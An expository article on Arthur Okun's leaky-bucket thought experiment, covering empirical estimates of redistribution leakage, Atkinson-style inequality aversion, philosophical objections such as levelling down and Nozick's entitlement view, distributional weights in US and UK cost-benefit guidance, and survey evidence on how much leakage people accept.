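# Okun's leaky bucket and the tradeoff between equality and efficiency

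## What Okun asked, and what leaks out of real transfers

The leaky bucket is a thought experiment about moving money from rich families to poor ones when some of it is lost on the way. It comes from Arthur Okun's *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), a short book on what markets should and should not decide. Okun (1928–1980) was an American macroeconomist who taught at Yale, chaired President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers and then worked at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington.

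Okun argued that differences in pay encourage effort and steer it into productive work, so a society that wants the output has to accept some inequality. "We can't have our cake of market efficiency and share it equally," he wrote, in a passage the moderator read aloud at Brookings' anniversary panel *40 Years Later* (2015).

In this argument, efficiency means getting the most total income from given resources, whoever ends up with it. Leakage is the share of the money taken from the richer party that never reaches the poorer one. Acceptable leakage is the largest leakage at which a person still favours the transfer. Economists can try to measure leakage, but acceptable leakage is a value judgment, and two people with the same data can set it at very different levels.

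### The experiment

Okun deliberately made his example artificial. Economics students learn to promote equality up to the point where the benefit of a little more equality equals the resulting loss of efficiency. Okun thought this rule gave some insight but was hard to use. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Equality vs. efficiency*, he pointed out that no legislator or voter can tell how much a proposed tax or benefit would add to equality or subtract from output. So he assumed the size of the leak, which leaves only the value judgment to make.

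Okun considered American families in 1974, when the poorest 20 percent had after-tax incomes averaging about $5,000 and the richest 5 percent averaged about $45,000. He imagined the government levying an extra tax on each rich family, averaging $4,000, or about 9 percent of income. Because there are four times as many poor families as rich ones, the tax could in principle give each poor family $1,000. But the money is carried in a leaky bucket, so some of it is lost on the way. Okun asked readers how much leakage they would accept and still support the plan. He told them that their answer "cannot be right or wrong", in the text reprinted in The Incidental Economist's *Okun’s leaky-bucket experiment*.

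| Leakage | Each poor family receives | What the rich give up per dollar that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $900 | $1.11 |
| 50% | $500 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $400 | $2.50 |
| 75% | $250 | $4.00 |
| 99% | $10 | $100.00 |

The last column is 1 ÷ (1 − leakage). It is worth having because economists who measure leaks often report them in that form.

Okun's own limit was a leak of 60 percent. At that rate, if one rich family loses $4,000 in a transfer to four poor families, each poor family gains $400 and the other $2,400 is lost. The five families together had $65,000 before the transfer and have $62,600 after it. This is a generous limit, but people tend to remember it as stricter. The Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw, speaking on the Brookings panel, recalled Okun as willing to tolerate "10 or 20 percent". Mankiw also recalled, more reliably, that Okun distinguished his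 position from that of the philosopher John Rawls, who would accept any leak as long as the people at the bottom gained.

The 60 percent figure applies to a transfer between two specific groups, one with nine times the income of the other. Someone who accepts that leak could still reject a much smaller one in a transfer between two families with similar incomes.

The experiment also concerns only the things that Okun thought money should settle. His book opens with what he called the domain of rights, which includes votes. Citizens hold votes equally and may not sell them, even though a sale would please both buyer and seller. According to a summary for economics students, Reed College's *Arthur Okun and the "Leaky Bucket"* (2016), he let such rights override efficiency and thought the case for a right to survival "compelling". The bucket experiment applies to the income still in dispute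 once these rights are settled.

### Where the money goes

The leak stands for lost efficiency, which Okun traced to four sources. Governments spend some of the money on collecting taxes, checking who qualifies and paying out benefits. The rich work less because they keep less of each extra dollar, and the poor work less because their benefits shrink as their earnings rise, which has the same effect as a tax. High tax rates may discourage saving and investment. Attitudes may also shift, so that people put less effort into getting ahead or acquiring skills. Okun included tax avoidance as well. In a line quoted in Econlib's *Arthur M. Okun*, he wrote that clever men will try to beat high tax rates "as surely as snow is followed by little boys on sleds".

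The labour economist Rebecca Blank turned this list into simple accounting. Blank (2002), in *Can equity and efficiency complement each other?*, starts with a tax that raises an amount T. Administration uses up C. Taxpayers change their behaviour and lose a further Lt of income, while recipients change theirs and lose Lr. Taxpayers may also gain something, G, from living in a society with less poverty, lower crime being the obvious example. Total income falls whenever

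Lt + Lr + C > G.

Leave G at zero for the moment. Taxpayers are then worse off by T + Lt and recipients better off by T − C − Lr, so that

leakage = (Lt + Lr + C) ÷ (T + Lt).

A critic of welfare programs, writing for the Independent Institute, a think tank, gives figures that fit the formula. Collecting one dollar costs taxpayers about $1.50, because of paperwork and distorted decisions about work, saving and spending. Administration takes ten cents of the dollar. Recipients lose another thirty cents of value through weaker work incentives and distorted choices, and ten more in proving that they qualify. They therefore gain fifty cents from the $1.50 that taxpayers give up, so two-thirds of the money has leaked, which is over Okun's limit. This result is uncertain because, although the cost to taxpayers comes from the Council of Economic Advisers, the thirty cents is the writer's own estimate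 and the final ten is an assumption.

### Lost income and lost welfare

Some of the income that leaks out is no loss to anybody. A worker who earns $40 an hour and pays 30 percent of it in tax keeps $28. If she has chosen her hours, the last hour she works earns her about as much as an hour off is worth to her, or roughly $28. When a small tax rise leads her to drop that hour, total income falls by $40, but dropping it leaves her hardly worse off, since she swaps $28 of pay for leisure worth about the same. The real loss is the $12 in tax that the government no longer collects and cannot pass on.

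Economists call this reasoning the envelope theorem. When people have already made the best choice open to them, changing that choice slightly barely affects their wellbeing, though it can affect the public budget a good deal. The argument holds for small changes and becomes less accurate as they get larger.

Okun's definition of efficiency and Blank's model both count the whole $40, though Blank notes that one could instead subtract the value of the extra leisure. This choice affects how to read any estimate of the leak. Because the income measure leaves out leisure, it makes a transfer that leads people to work less look worse than it is for them, and a program that pushes people into work look better than it is.

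### How large the leaks are

Okun ended his book by urging social scientists to put more effort into measuring leakages. Some early evidence came from experiments the US government funded in the 1970s with a negative income tax, a cash guarantee that shrinks as a family earns more. Burtless reviewed the results in 1986 and, as Blank reports, concluded that the government spent almost two dollars to raise family incomes by one, mostly because recipients worked less. Each dollar of spending added 53 cents to family income, a leak of 47 percent before counting any loss to taxpayers. For that loss, Blank cites a 1985 estimate by Ballard and colleagues of 13 to 24 cents per dollar of revenue. Combining the two gives a total leak of 53 to 57 percent, just inside Okun's limit. The calculation is crude because it combines recipients' lost income with taxpayers' lost welfare.

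More recent work measures welfare throughout. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, estimated what it would cost the US government to make people at each income level one dollar better off by adjusting the tax schedule. The cost would be one dollar at every level if taxes had no effect on behaviour. Because they do, the cost depends on how many people have incomes near each level, what tax rates they face and how strongly they respond. Hendren took the incomes and tax rates from every US income tax return for 2012, and the strength of the responses from earlier studies.

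Giving high earners a dollar's benefit through lower tax rates cost the government only about 65 cents, because they reported more income and some of the revenue came back. Giving low earners a dollar's benefit through the earned income tax credit, a federal supplement to low wages, cost about $1.15, because some people adjusted their earnings to get more of it. Okun's bucket carries money from rich to poor, so the tax cut has to be reversed. Making high earners one dollar worse off raises about 65 cents, which provides 0.65 ÷ 1.15, or about 57 cents, of benefit to low earners. The leak is about 43 percent, and each dollar of benefit to low earners costs high earners about $1.77. Hendren gives a rounder range of $1.50 to $2, which is a leak of between a third and a half.

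Hendren could show from the shape of the income distribution alone that a dollar of benefit costs more to deliver to the poor than to the rich, with the dividing line at an income of around $43,000. The size of the gap, however, depends on the borrowed estimates of behaviour. An earlier version of his work, which Equitable Growth's *Calculating the leak in Okun's bucket* describes, estimated the leak from a tax on people making at least $400,000 to pay for a larger earned income tax credit. It came to 34 cents on the dollar with one set of studies and 56 cents with another.

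All of Hendren's figures fall below 60 percent. A person who applied Okun's limit in 2012 would have wanted the United States to redistribute somewhat more than it did, while a person who applied the limit Mankiw remembered would have wanted it to redistribute less. But Hendren's estimates are for small changes to an existing tax system. Leaks tend to grow as tax rates rise, so a 43 percent leak on the next dollar may understate the leak from a much larger transfer.

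Governments help the poor through more than taxes and tax credits. In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020) used existing studies of policy effects to compare 133 US policy changes from the past half-century. For each policy they calculated the marginal value of public funds, which is the amount beneficiaries would be willing to pay for the policy divided by its net cost to the government, counting later changes in tax receipts and benefit payments. A plain cash transfer that changed nobody's behaviour would score 1.

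Most policies for adults scored between 0.5 and 2. Housing vouchers, food stamps and other in-kind benefits scored from 0.65 to 1.04, and cash welfare and tax credits for poor households scored from below zero to 1.20. Cuts in top tax rates scored from 1.16 to infinity, where infinity means the cut paid for itself.

Dividing a transfer's score by the score of the tax that funds it shows how much leaks from Okun's bucket. At the low end of the estimates for top tax rates, high earners give up $1.16 for each dollar raised. If that dollar is spent on vouchers or food stamps, the leak is between 10 and 44 percent. At the high end, raising the top rate brings in no revenue, so nothing reaches recipients. The data don't firmly establish which end is right. For the 1981 cut in the top rate from 70 to 50 percent, the best estimate of the score is infinity, but the margin of error extends down to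 1. Any single figure for the leak therefore relies on tax estimates that are less certain than the figure suggests.

### Whether the conflict is inescapable

In his closing pages Okun called the conflict between equality and efficiency "inescapable". The results for children are the best evidence against him. Spending on the health and education of low-income children scored above 5 on average in Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's comparison. In four large expansions of children's health insurance, they found that each dollar of initial spending eventually returned $1.78 to the government, because the children grew up to pay more tax and draw fewer benefits. Three of the four expansions repaid their full cost. A transfer that repays its full cost takes nothing from the rich in the long run, so it avoids the tradeoff Okun described.

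Taken literally, then, Okun's claim is false. The evidence has limits, because the returns take decades to arrive and depend heavily on estimates of what the children go on to earn. Some programs for the young also scored lower, including job training, college subsidies that failed to get more people through college, and transfers to disabled children and their families. Those transfers may still be well worth having, but they redistribute with some loss, as Okun described.

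Blank argued in 2002 that a transfer should leak little, or might even add to total income, in three circumstances. One is when recipients cannot respond to it. A disabled person who cannot work will not cut his hours, and a small child has no savings to run down. But relatives can still respond. Blank cites studies in which public welfare payments displaced some of the money and time that families gave one another, and she concludes that only people who are both unable to respond and socially isolated receive transfers with no such loss. A program for widows who get no help from their families would give families a reason to stop helping.

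Another is when the program makes help conditional on work. Blank cites two 1990s experiments that randomly assigned welfare recipients to a new program or the ordinary one. In Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, single mothers who left welfare and worked at least 30 hours a week received half the difference between their earnings and a fairly high benchmark. The Minnesota Family Investment Program let women keep part of their benefits as they earned more, and required them to look for work. Among long-term welfare recipients, income rose by $1.95 for each dollar of transfers in Canada and $2.48 in Minnesota, compared with 53 cents in the negative income tax experiments.

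These figures, which suggest a bucket that fills on the way, measure only income. Much of the gain is pay for extra hours of work, and the figures leave out what those hours were worth to the mothers, for instance as time with their children. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser ran into this problem with the US welfare reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. Even with 27 large randomised trials covering more than 100,000 families, they could not tell whether the families would have paid to be in the reformed programs or paid to stay out. The Minnesota result also varied between groups. Single parents who had only recently applied for welfare gained 97 cents per dollar, while two-parent families gained 40 cents, a worse leak than the one Burtless reported.

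Blank's remaining circumstance is a transfer that works as an investment, and later research has mostly supported her. Her examples included vaccination, preschool and a federal nutrition program for mothers and infants that returned an estimated $3.50 per dollar over 18 years. The high scores for children's health and education are consistent with this. She also included the Job Corps, a training program for disadvantaged teenagers, with an estimated two dollars of benefit per dollar spent, but job training did worse in the 2020 comparison, which gives some reason to doubt that example.

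Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026), in *The Core Value of Public Policy Should be Equality*, go much further and call the tradeoff a myth. They plot US income growth against income inequality in three-year periods from 1947 to 2024 and find that income grew more slowly in the more unequal periods. This is weak evidence about leakage, because the points fall into two eras, an equal and fast-growing one followed by an unequal and slow-growing one, and many other things changed between them. A correlation across the whole economy also doesn't show how much of a particular $4,000 tax would reach a poor family. They cite stronger evidence from Hope and Limberg, who studied major tax cuts for the rich in 18 wealthy countries between 1965 and 2015. The cuts raised the top 1 percent's share of income with no detectable effect on growth. If so, the leak through saving and investment may be small. Losses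 through tax shelters could still be large, since sheltering income reduces tax revenue whether or not the economy slows.

Okun may not have meant his claim as literally as his critics take it. On the Brookings panel, Mankiw distinguished policies that move a country along the tradeoff from policies that shift the whole tradeoff outward, and said that Okun had put schooling for disadvantaged people in the second group. On that reading, equality and efficiency conflict only once a government has used up the policies that improve both. Justin Wolfers, another economist on the panel, doubted that the United States was near that point, and said it could still gain in both by addressing discrimination, monopoly power and mass incarceration. Melissa Kearney, who studies poverty programs, was less willing to dismiss the tradeoff. Even the earned income tax credit, which economists like because it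 rewards work, has to shrink as a family's income rises, which gives the second earner in a married couple with two minimum-wage jobs a reason to stay at home.

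## What an acceptable leak implies about welfare and aggregation

The leakage a person accepts shows how much more they think a dollar is worth to a poor family than to a rich one. Okun would let the rich give up $2.50 for each dollar that reached the poor, so he valued a poor family's dollar at 2.5 times a rich family's. Economists call this ratio a welfare weight. Extending it consistently to families with other incomes requires a welfare function, a rule that ranks income distributions by turning everyone's income into one number.

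### Atkinson's rule

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed the best-known welfare function in 1970. He built it on explicit value judgments, which he assigned to a hypothetical independent judge, as *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains. The judge values a family's income I at

w(I) = I^(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − ε),

or at log I when ε is 1, and then adds up the values for all families. The number ε is inequality aversion. It sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as its recipient gets richer, because an extra dollar for a family with income I adds 1 ÷ I^ε to the total. If ε is zero, every dollar counts the same. If ε is 1, a dollar counts half as much for a family with twice the income, and if ε is 2, a quarter as much.

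The rule for small transfers follows in one step. Taking a dollar from a family with income R costs 1 ÷ R^ε. If a share b leaks out, a family with income P gains (1 − b) ÷ P^ε. The judge is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives

acceptable leakage = 1 − (P ÷ R)^ε.

| ε | Value of the poor family's dollar at 9 to 1 | Acceptable leakage at 9 to 1 | Acceptable leakage at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
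| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.42 | 2.5 | 60% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 67% | 29% |
| 1 | 9 | 89% | 50% |
| 2 | 81 | 99% | 75% |

Okun's 60 percent leak corresponds to an ε of about 0.42. A person with that ε would accept a leak of only 25 percent in a transfer from one family to another with half its income.

The formula uses only the ratio of the two incomes, so doubling everyone's income leaves the acceptable leakage unchanged. This is convenient but not obviously right, since someone might accept a large leak to get a family out of hunger but only a much smaller one to help a family on $100,000 catch up with a family on $900,000.

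Less leakage is acceptable on larger transfers because each dollar transferred narrows the gap. After Okun's transfer, the rich family has $41,000 and each poor family has $5,400, so the ratio of their incomes has fallen from 9 to about 7.6. With ε at 0.42, the acceptable leak on the last dollar is only 57 percent. This is why Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, got a slightly higher ε of 0.43 when they solved for the full $4,000. They also considered a transfer that equalizes the incomes of one rich and one poor family, with a 60 percent leak. The rich family pays $28,571 and both end up with about $16,429. A judge who must accept or reject the whole transfer needs an ε of about 0.85 to accept it, twice what the first dollar requires.

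Atkinson used the same function to ask how much income a society could lose in exchange for complete equality. The equally distributed equivalent income is the income that, if every family had it, the judge would consider as good as the actual distribution. Take one family on $45,000 and one on $5,000, with ε at 0.5, so that the value of an income is proportional to its square root. The square roots are about 212.1 and 70.7, their average is 141.4, and the square of that is $20,000. The judge would therefore be as satisfied with $20,000 for each family as with the present incomes, which average $25,000. Reaching equality at $20,000 would take $25,000 from the rich family and deliver $15,000 to the poor one, so the judge would accept a leak of up to 40 percent on the whole transfer, compared with 67 percent on the first dollar.

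The measure can reverse the ranking of countries. Gaspar and colleagues put average household income per person in 2015 at $24,128 in the United States and $18,495 in Sweden. The United States stays ahead when ε is 0.5, with $20,880 to Sweden's $17,470, but falls behind when ε is 1.5, with $14,404 to Sweden's $15,478.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a different welfare function, which multiplies average income by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With two families, a dollar for the poorer one counts three times as much as a dollar for the richer one, however far apart their incomes are, so the acceptable leakage is always 67 percent. Someone who would accept leakage of up to 67 percent when one family has nine times the income of the other could be using Sen's function or Atkinson's with ε at 0.5. Her answer when one family has only twice the income of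 the other would show which she is using, because the acceptable leakage is still 67 percent under Sen's function but 29 percent under Atkinson's.

### Reasons for accepting a leak

The same value of ε can reflect different reasons for giving the poor family's dollar more weight. Money may do less for people who have plenty of it, and utilitarians, who rank outcomes by total wellbeing, need no other reason. Prioritarians add that a gain in wellbeing matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off others are. Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, so they see some value in narrowing the gap apart from its effect on anyone's wellbeing.

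Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, expresses the difference between utilitarians and prioritarians in symbols. If u is a person's wellbeing, a utilitarian weights an extra dollar for her by u′, the wellbeing it adds. A prioritarian weights it by g′(u) × u′, where g′(u) shrinks as her wellbeing rises. Suppose a dollar adds nine times as much wellbeing for Okun's poor family as for his rich one. A utilitarian then accepts a leak of up to 89 percent. A prioritarian who also counts the poor family's gains in wellbeing double gives their dollar 18 times the weight of the rich family's and accepts a leak of up to 94 percent.

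HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance on valuing future benefits, *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, cites values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. With any of them, a utilitarian would accept a leak of at least 89 percent in Okun's example, compared with his own limit of 60 percent. Okun may have thought that the value of money falls more slowly, or he may have had a reason for caution unrelated to wellbeing.

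The views have different implications when the leak is large. The table applies them to Okun's transfer of $4,000 to four poor families. It assumes that the wellbeing a dollar adds is inversely proportional to income, and that egalitarians care about wellbeing as well as equality.

| View | 0% leak | 60% leak | 99% leak | 100% leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total income | Indifferent | No | No | No |
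| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | Only if priority is strong | No |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indifferent |
| Egalitarianism | Yes | Yes | Depends on the weight of equality | Better in one respect |

With a 99 percent leak, the rich family loses $4,000 so that each poor family can have $10. A prioritarian approves only if her view of how money's value diminishes and her priority for the poor together give an ε above about 2.1. Maximin ranks distributions only by the position of the worst off, so it ranks the transfer as an improvement. Rawls intended his version for the basic institutions of a society and not for single transfers, so this result is a weaker objection to his theory than to maximin as a general rule. With a 100 percent leak, the poor families get nothing and maximin ranks the two distributions equally. A refinement called leximin breaks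 such ties by comparing the next worst off, moving upwards until it finds a difference. It ranks the transfer as worse because the rich family loses and nobody gains.

### Levelling down

The 100 percent case is the basis of a well-known argument against egalitarianism, which Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit argued that if inequality is bad in itself, removing it must make things better in one way, even if it harms some people and helps nobody. A standard example is blinding the sighted so that they are no better off than the blind. Most people see nothing good in that. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they value only gains to people, and levelling down produces none.

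Egalitarians reply that "better in one way" is a weak claim. Hardly any of them care about equality alone, so they can reject the transfer on the grounds that the rich family's loss outweighs the gain in equality. The American philosopher Larry Temkin went further and attacked the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Many people think it is bad when the cruel prosper while the decent suffer, and would still think so if bringing the cruel down helped nobody.

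Temkin's reply shows that the egalitarian position is consistent, though it won't persuade someone who sees no good in $4,000 disappearing. The disagreement has a smaller effect with ordinary leaks. An egalitarian sees some value in the tax itself, before any of the money arrives, so she will accept somewhat more leakage than a utilitarian who agrees with her about wellbeing.

### Who owns the water

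All of these views depend only on incomes before and after the transfer, not on how the rich family got its money. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this history determines whether a distribution is just. People are entitled to what they acquired fairly, or received from someone who freely gave or traded it. In his example, incomes start in whatever distribution the reader considers just, and a million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer and the original distribution is gone, but everyone who paid chose to pay. Nozick held that taxing him to restore it would take what is rightfully his. On this view, Okun's transfer would be wrong even if the bucket didn't leak.

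One reply is that the rich family's $45,000 depends on courts, roads and schools that taxes pay for. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argued in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that people therefore have no claim to their pre-tax income independent of the tax system. Nozick also accepted that past theft and conquest should be rectified, and few large holdings have a history entirely free of such wrongs.

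Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne concede part of Nozick's point in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. Judging policies only by who benefits implies that forcing a woman to go jogging is no worse than persuading her if the benefits are the same, and they would reject that implication. But they point out that even if we consider only policies that violate no rights, we still have to decide how much priority to give the worse off. Okun took a similar approach by putting rights first. Someone who thinks that earning money creates a real but limited claim to it can also reflect that claim by accepting less leakage, which might explain Okun's caution.

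### Many small losses against one large gain

Okun's transfer takes $4,000 from one family. Most taxes spread their cost over millions of people, so it matters whether small losses add up.

Suppose a program gives $1,000 to one person with an income of $5,000 by taking $1 each from people with incomes of $45,000. With ε at 1, the gain is worth log(6,000 ÷ 5,000), or about 0.182, and each loss is worth log(45,000 ÷ 44,999), or about 0.0000222, so 8,205 losses outweigh the gain. In terms of the bucket, $8,205 goes in and $1,000 comes out, a leak of 88 percent. With ε at 2, it takes 67,499 losses to outweigh the gain. At any finite ε, enough one-dollar losses will outweigh the poor person's gain, and the transfer will be rejected.

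The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a case where this kind of adding up seems wrong. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought we should rescue Jones at once, no matter how many people are watching.

The defence of adding up small losses is that they recur. Losing one dollar is trivial, but if the government ran the program for 10,000 poor people in turn, each payer would lose $10,000. A rule that ignores every loss because it is small sets no obvious limit on the total.

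Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved a theorem about the conflict in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). One of its conditions is replication invariance, which means that if one policy is better than another, it remains better when the whole population is copied. They showed that anyone who accepts this condition and denies that tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off has to accept maximin. Maximin requires imposing substantial losses on any number of well-off people for a tiny gain to the worst off.

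An example with invented numbers illustrates the proof. One person is badly off and nine are well off. Two assumptions seem modest. The first is that it is an improvement if the badly off person loses 1 unit of wellbeing and the other nine gain 10 units each. The second is that it is an improvement to give a badly off person 5 units by taking 1 unit from every well-off person, however many there are.

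Now copy the population until there are 100 badly off and 900 well-off people, and carry out the first policy. The badly off are 1 unit below where they started and the well off are 10 above. Next, take 1 unit from each of the 900, give 5 units to one badly off person, and have that person share them equally with the other 99. Sharing among the badly off only reduces inequality, so it shouldn't make things worse. Do this eleven times. The well off have now lost 11 units each, which leaves them 1 below their starting point. The badly off have gained 55 units in total, or 0.55 each, which leaves them 0.45 below theirs. Everyone is worse off than at the start, even though the assumptions imply that no step made things worse.

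We therefore have to drop at least one assumption. Utilitarians and prioritarians give up the protection against many small losses, and supporters of leximin give up aggregation. Another option is to give up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss a rule called the geometric Gini, which gives the best-off person's wellbeing a weight of 1 and doubles the weight for each person further down. It ranks two people with 3 and 10 units above two people with 5 each, by 16 to 15. If we duplicate both populations, the ranking reverses, and four people with 5 each win by 75 to 66. It is hard to see why adding an identical pair to each population should change which one is better.

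Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, found that the result also depends on how one states the aggregation principle. If large gains to some fixed number of people always outweigh one person's small loss, the conflict remains even without replication invariance. If the gains have to reach a large enough share of the population, the two principles are compatible, but then the same gains and losses can count as an improvement in a small country and not in a large one.

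A person who agrees with Scanlon about Jones may therefore have no single acceptable leakage. She might accept a 95 percent leak when thousands of people lose a dollar each, but reject it when one family loses the whole amount. Atkinson's function can't represent her view, because it counts a thousand one-dollar losses as slightly less bad than one thousand-dollar loss, never as negligible.

### Weights in government cost-benefit analysis

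Governments make these choices when they evaluate policies. Standard cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay for each effect, which amounts to setting ε at zero. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, describe a policy that is worth $100 to a corporate attorney and costs a custodial worker $90. It passes with a net benefit of $10, although the custodian very probably loses more wellbeing than the attorney gains.

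The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) briefly offered federal agencies an alternative in Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. In a 2023 draft, OMB suggested calculating a group's weight by dividing its median income by the national median and raising the result to the power of −1.4 (quoted in John Q, 2023, *Utilitarianism comes to benefit-cost analysis*). A dollar for the median household would then count about 50 times as much as a dollar for a household on $1 million. Between Okun's families the ratio would be about 22, which implies an acceptable leakage of 95 percent.

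Most of the peer reviewers OMB consulted thought the proposal's changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised, according to one of them in *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4*. OMB's final version, issued in November 2023, kept weighting as an option and applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so the next month and reinstated the 2003 circular (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). That circular calls for a separate description of distributional effects and does not endorse weights.

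Britain leaves more to judgment. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, defines value for money as a balanced judgment that includes how costs and benefits fall on different groups and places. It warns officials against rejecting a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold, and leaves the balancing to decision makers. The Department for Transport has developed a method for applying distributional weights, which it reviews in *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*.

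Acland and Greenberg argue that analysts should use utility weights but not equity weights. Utility weights reflect that a dollar adds more wellbeing when its recipient is poor, and they say an analysis without them undercounts what happens to poor people. Equity weights give extra importance to the wellbeing of the poor, as prioritarians would. Acland and Greenberg want to leave that judgment to officials who answer to voters. If an analyst builds equity weights into the total, a higher total could mean more wellbeing, a more equal distribution or both, and officials can't tell which.

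Some economists reject utility weights too. They treat cost-benefit analysis as a test of whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, which requires unweighted dollars. Acland and Greenberg accept the logic but reply that such a test no longer measures welfare. The test also doesn't require the winners to pay, so the custodian would presumably never receive the attorney's $90.

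Hammitt's criticism is harder to answer. Acland and Greenberg treat the value of a dollar at different incomes as a technical question, but people's choices show which outcomes they prefer, not how much more wellbeing one outcome gives them than another. Willingness to gamble doesn't settle the question either, since someone may turn down a fair bet because she dislikes risk, not because extra money would do little for her. Researchers can instead ask people to rate their happiness, but must then assume that a six out of ten means the same for everyone. Hammitt concludes that utility weights also require judgment, so officials need to know what the analyst assumed.

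Analysts can help by reporting the ε at which a policy switches between a net benefit and a net loss. If the attorney earns four times as much as the custodian, the $10 net benefit becomes a loss at any ε above about 0.08, so the exact figure hardly matters. It matters a good deal if a small transfer between Okun's families leaks 92 percent, because the transfer passes at OMB's 1.4 but fails at the 1.0 that the British Treasury uses for discounting.

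## How much leakage people accept when asked

Since Okun gave his own answer of 60 percent, other economists have put versions of his question to students and to samples of the public, and converted the answers into values of ε. Some researchers describe a transfer and state how much of it leaks, while others ask people to choose between two societies, one richer and one more equal. The transfer questions usually give values below 0.5 and the society questions values above 1, although both methods would give the same number if each person had a fixed ε.

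### Transfers and societies

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, gave leaky-bucket questions to students in Australia and Israel. In one version, according to a reader's note on the paper, students decided how much of a $1,000 tax on someone ten times as rich as the recipient had to arrive for the tax to be worthwhile. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, report that the median ε was between 0.1 and 0.2. If we treat the $1,000 as a small transfer, a student with an ε in that range would want at least $630 to $790 to arrive. For Okun's families, the acceptable leak would be 20 to 36 percent, well below his own limit.

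Seidl (*Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, 2003) objected that the questionnaire gave students no way to perceive inequality as the Atkinson or Gini measures define it. He also argued that it forced them to answer as if they liked inequality, which would make it useless for measuring how much they disliked it. In a later experiment, Camacho Cuena, Neugebauer and Seidl (*Leaky bucket Paradoxes in income inequality perceptions*, 2004) found that at most a third of subjects sometimes answered as the theory predicts. Most of the others seemed to think that if one person loses income, the other must lose some too for inequality to stay the same, a rule that no value of ε describes. Still, Seidl objected to one questionnaire, and transfer questions with quite different designs have also given fairly low values of ε.

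Choices between societies give much higher values of ε. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, had Swedish students choose between imagined societies and between lotteries, and found a median ε of 2 to 3. Someone with an ε in that range would accept a leak of at least 99 percent in a transfer between Okun's families. Pirttilä and Uusitalo give the study's median as 1 to 2, but even an ε of 1 would be several times the values from Australia and Israel.

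A person who doesn't know where she would end up in an imagined society may choose the more equal one to avoid being poor herself. Her answer would then measure caution about risk rather than concern for equality. Carlsson and colleagues found that most people would also pay something to live in a more equal society, so caution was not their only motive.

Beckman and colleagues used leaky buckets to compare risk aversion with inequality aversion in *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position* (2004). Some choices involved only individual risk. In others, people chose a distribution either knowing their place in it or behind a veil of ignorance, before learning their place. People took slightly more risk in the individual choices than behind the veil, but the difference was small enough that treating inequality aversion as risk aversion caused no serious error. A single value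 of ε still fitted their choices badly, because they protected themselves against bad outcomes while also pursuing large gains, which someone with a high ε would care little about.

### The Finnish survey

Pirttilä and Uusitalo asked the same people both kinds of question. In 2006 they mailed a questionnaire to 3,000 randomly chosen Finns aged 18 to 75. About 45 percent replied, and the researchers reweighted the answers to match the population by sex, age, education and employment.

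The transfer question was about a tax on people with more than €3,300 a month after tax, to help people with less than €800. Respondents were told that only part of each €100 would reach the poor, because high earners might work less and administration would use up some of the money. The wage question compared two possible outcomes of national wage negotiations. In the more equal one, which was close to actual Finnish wages, a low earner made €1,570 a month, a middle earner €2,340 and a high earner €3,480. In the other, middle pay was about 10 percent higher, but the pay gaps were wider.

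Each person received one version of each question. Pirttilä and Uusitalo built the two versions around the same value of ε, so a person with that value would be indifferent between the options in both questions.

| ε tested | Amount of each €100 that reaches the poor | Favour the transfer | Less equal wages (low, middle, high) | Prefer the more equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 29.6% | €1,045, €2,580, €6,371 | 71.7% |
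| 1 | €25 | 28.6% | €1,280, €2,580, €5,190 | 66.0% |
| 2 | €6 | 23.1% | €1,460, €2,580, €4,560 | 60.7% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 23.5% | €1,540, €2,580, €4,340 | 58.2% |

The researchers concluded that the median ε was below 0.5 on the transfer question and above 3 on the wage question. Many people's own two answers also conflicted. A person with a single ε should choose the more equal option in both questions or in neither, but 320 of the 505 people who opposed the transfer preferred the more equal wages.

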